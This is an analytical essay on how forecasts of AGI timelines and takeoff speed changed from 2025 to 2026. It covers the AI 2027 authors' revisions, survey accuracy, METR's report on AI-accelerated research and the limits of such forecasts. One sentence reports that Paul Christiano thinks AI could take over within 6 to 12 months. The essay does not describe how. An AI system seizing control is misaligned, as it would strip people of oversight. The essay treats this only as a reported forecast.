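Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, have kept an unusually full record of their forecasts. The table draws mainly on AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It gives each man's median date for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

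| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What they say moved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | (Publication of *AI 2027*) |
| July 2025 | 2028 | 2033 | Errors in their model, and signs that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | A conversation between Kokotajlo and Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario, and early results from a new model |
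| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding agents |

Some newspapers overstated the retreat by comparing 2027, the most likely year in the original forecast, with the median of the new one. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the median comes well after the most likely year. Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

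Most of this had little to do with GPT-5. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks down a five-year delay in the predicted arrival of AI that outperforms the best human programmers:

- About two years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had ignored the way software research gets harder, and it contained a bug.
- About one year came from expecting slower growth in computing power and staff.
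- About one year came from counting the computing power that experiments need.
- About one year came from revised estimates of other quantities. Of this, 0.6 years reflected time horizons that had grown more slowly than expected.

They therefore attribute about an eighth of the total to the measured performance of new models. Kokotajlo's move in August is the most likely case of overreaction, since he added about a year and a half to his forecast in the month GPT-5 was released, but he was responding to a wider discussion of the year's progress.

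The forecasters also changed their views on takeoff. In the old model, each doubling of AI's effect on the speed of research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling took 1.2 times as long as the one before when only the AI's research judgement improved. If the first doubling took three months, five doublings would take about 8 months at the old ratio and 22 at the new one. The new model still gave a 38 percent chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median, partly because it allowed for growing computing power.

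This was a real reduction in confidence in the abruptness claim and in the stronger feedback claim, that acceleration sustains itself. It came from a new way of estimating how fast AI's research judgement improves, based on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills. Kokotajlo wrote that, at this stage, disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about the model's inputs. He also suspected that if takeoff came later, it might be extremely fast, because so many chips would have accumulated by then.

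Kokotajlo moved his AGI date later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026. If each forecast had made full use of what he knew, the direction of the next change would have been hard to predict, and four changes in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in eight. This is weak evidence that he adjusted too slowly rather than overreacting to one product.

### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

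Epoch AI compared what happened in 2025 with the predictions 421 people made in a survey by the website AI Digest. The first four rows are standard tests related to AI research. On RE-Bench, which sets open-ended machine learning problems, a strong human result scores 1.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
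| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

In a year when journalists reported disappointing AI progress, models performed roughly as a group of enthusiastic forecasters had expected. Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

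The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck, because errors in opposite directions partly offset each other. People who answered before OpenAI announced o3 were about 30 percent too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10 percent too high. Epoch AI concludes that many people slightly overreacted to o3. This is a clearer case of people making too much of one product than anything in the AI 2027 forecasters' record, and in this case the product was a success.

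People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted scores on the AI research tests about as accurately as people who expected such machines later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. One reason is that people can agree about test scores and disagree about what high scores mean. Someone who thinks the tests leave out most of what matters can predict rapid improvement on them and still expect human-level machines to take decades. The 2025 results had a Bayes factor close to 1 as evidence for one group's views over the other's.

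### Almost everyone too slow

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts, including Todd's own. In August 2025, he predicted, as part of a forecasting panel, that AI would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026.

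The AI Digest forecasters had predicted 40 percent a year earlier than Todd's 32 percent. The two groups may have started from different baselines, because OpenAI's figure for o3 was about 24 percent and Epoch AI's was closer to 19. Todd instead attributes his error to uncertainty about whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, which often led him to guess halfway between the old rate and the new one.

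Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion by the end of the year may turn out to be too high.

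Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress, a forecast Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

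According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Developments that company leaders expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Most forecasters were right about the wider economy, where AI had not yet had large effects on output or employment.

Marcus's forecasts fared badly, and he was wrong to infer from a disappointing summer that the paradigm had stalled. His central claim, that larger models would not reach AGI without fundamental innovation, is harder to judge because developers have not relied on size alone.

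### The reversal of 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, moved their forecasts earlier, mainly because time horizons were now doubling in about four months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It made only minor changes to their takeoff forecasts. Cotra (2026) also found that she had expected too little, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she guessed that the 50 percent time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model was at about 12 hours, though the estimate was very uncertain.

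In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simpler method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They assumed that the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the excess doubled every five months, and that a speed-up of 20 would amount to full automation. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall median for automated coding was November 2027. Although their forecast dates had moved earlier, in the same update they lowered the chance of a very fast takeoff, because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from better software.

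METR's report on Anthropic then moved the forecasts much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) took the report to mean that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its previous rate. They now expect AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given this only a 50 percent chance before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to match top experts in virtually every field will arrive before 2028.

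Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Mowshowitz (2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*) reports that Paul Christiano, long the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

### Whether the evidence reached the feedback claim

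METR's finding does bear on feedback. The measure most relevant to feedback is AI's estimated effect on research speed. After the February grading, the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this effect was furthest behind, at only 17 percent of what *AI 2027* had predicted, while test scores and data centres were much closer to schedule. By November, Lifland and colleagues put the effect five months ahead of the scenario.

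Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the jump from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts in every field needs separate evidence. Many people who forecast later dates accept that AI may soon automate AI research. They think progress will then slow because companies will lack data from other fields, which they can collect only by using AI in those fields. METR did not study that jump, so its report gives these people no reason to change their minds about it.

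In the AI Futures Model, evidence about when AI will arrive can also change beliefs about takeoff. In the December 2025 version, 17 percent of all simulations had a takeoff at least as aggressive as the one in the old model, compared with 35 percent of those in which AI outperformed the best programmers by 2027. Early arrival thus multiplied the odds of such a takeoff by about 2.6. This is partly because a strong effect of automation speeds up progress both before and after that threshold, which is sensible. But AI Futures Project also built in a correlation between how fast coding and research judgement improve. The link between early arrival and fast takeoff in the model therefore partly reflects that assumption, and Kokotajlo himself was not sure that the two go together.

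A second problem is how far to trust a surprising measurement. The most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' August models gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Suppose someone believed that figure, and that METR would report something like 1.7 with probability 0.5 if the speed-up really was that large and 0.05 if it was smaller. METR's report would then raise the probability of a speed-up that large from 0.04 to only about 0.29. Accepting METR's estimate at face value therefore requires having trusted the old model much less than its output suggests. Lifland and colleagues do accept it, by keeping only the simulations that match it. They suspect that the model was wrong and list possible reasons, but had reached no firm conclusion when they published.

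Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings a few weeks earlier, gives specific reasons to think the estimate is too high. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made their work as much as 12 times faster. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that the company would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their staff to avoid going back to an older model. That implies that AI makes individual work only about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The two companies may differ, but probably not by that much.

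He also finds people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". A large move in one direction can be justified. If someone gives automated research by the end of 2027 a probability of 0.3, and a result with a 4 percent chance would raise it to 0.6, not getting that result should lower it only to about 0.29. But it would be a mistake to count every fast result and explain away every slow one. Google DeepMind's report of no significant speed-up tests whether people make this mistake. So does its return to the group of leading developers, which Tadepalli takes as evidence that AI's help with research does not yet determine who leads.

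### Falling share prices and rising capabilities

The Nasdaq Composite, a stock index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on November 5, 2026. According to The Next Web, this left it about 12 percent below its October record. METR published its report on Anthropic the same day. Four days later, Anthropic released the model that set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. None of these worries is about what the models can do. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St., while Xinhua reported that quarterly revenue at Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, had doubled in a year.

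Weak revenue at one company can mislead forecasters about the whole paradigm. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. By Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together had already earned more than superforecasters expected, so the shortfall was specific to OpenAI rather than to the technology. Someone who judged the paradigm by share prices or OpenAI's accounts would have become less confident in the arrival claim in the same weeks that direct measurements gave reason for more confidence.

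### Tasks that nobody can easily check

The sceptics' best reply to the record of 2026 is that AI has improved most where a computer can check the answer. The two tests in which AI agents failed at research support this. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's time horizon seems to be about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. The forecast had been four times longer. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the time horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's. It is therefore 40 to 60 times longer on the easiest work to check than on ordinary company work.

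Patel quotes Toby Ord's observation that AI can increasingly prove theorems but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. He accepts this but argues that it matters less in AI research than in mathematics, where the goal is understanding. AI companies want training methods that work, and they can find many of those by trying a huge number of combinations of known ideas. His argument is strong for improvements that show up in a quick experiment, but weaker for a change of paradigm.

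*AI Takeoff* (Bodkin, 2026) separates two kinds of research judgement. One is knowing which small experiments will still work at full scale, which AI can learn because the large run eventually shows which ones did. The other is knowing whether a measured gain is worth anything in real use, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at both by three standard deviations of human skill a year, at the 2025 pace of progress, Bodkin's model predicts AI that matches top experts everywhere in June 2027. If AI improves at judging real-world value by only half a standard deviation a year, the date moves to February 2029.

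These rates are guesses, but in this model a severe weakness in uncheckable work delays the process by about twenty months and does not stop it. A sceptic who expects decades of delay would need to argue that judgement in such work hardly improves at all, or that something else is missing.

### What these forecasts cannot show

Most people in the AI Digest survey found it through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. Of those with experience in AI, 80 percent had five years or less. We therefore can't infer from their accuracy how well AI researchers in general would have done. Only about a third gave usable ranges with their forecasts. The revenue ranges were meant to have an 80 percent chance of containing the answer, but only 58 percent of them did.

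The wording of a question can change a forecast more than new evidence does. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. That 69-year gap is far larger than any revision to the AI 2027 forecasts. A change of a few years between two surveys could easily come from differences in the questions or in who chose to answer.

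Forecasters influence one another and react to the same news, so we can't count their changes of mind as independent evidence. Kokotajlo changed his forecast after talking to Greenblatt, and Lifland once changed his partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Many of the changes in November 2026 trace back to one report about one company, so together they provide little more evidence than the report itself.

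Forecasters have also mainly scored predictions that resolve quickly, such as those about test results and revenue. None of the questions in these reviews covered whether progress would accelerate once AI could do AI research, or what people would believe about that if language models stalled. A survey could ask for both probabilities now. Without them, when a forecaster moves an AGI date by two years, readers can't tell whether the forecaster expects AI to be able to do AI research sooner, faster progress after that, or both.
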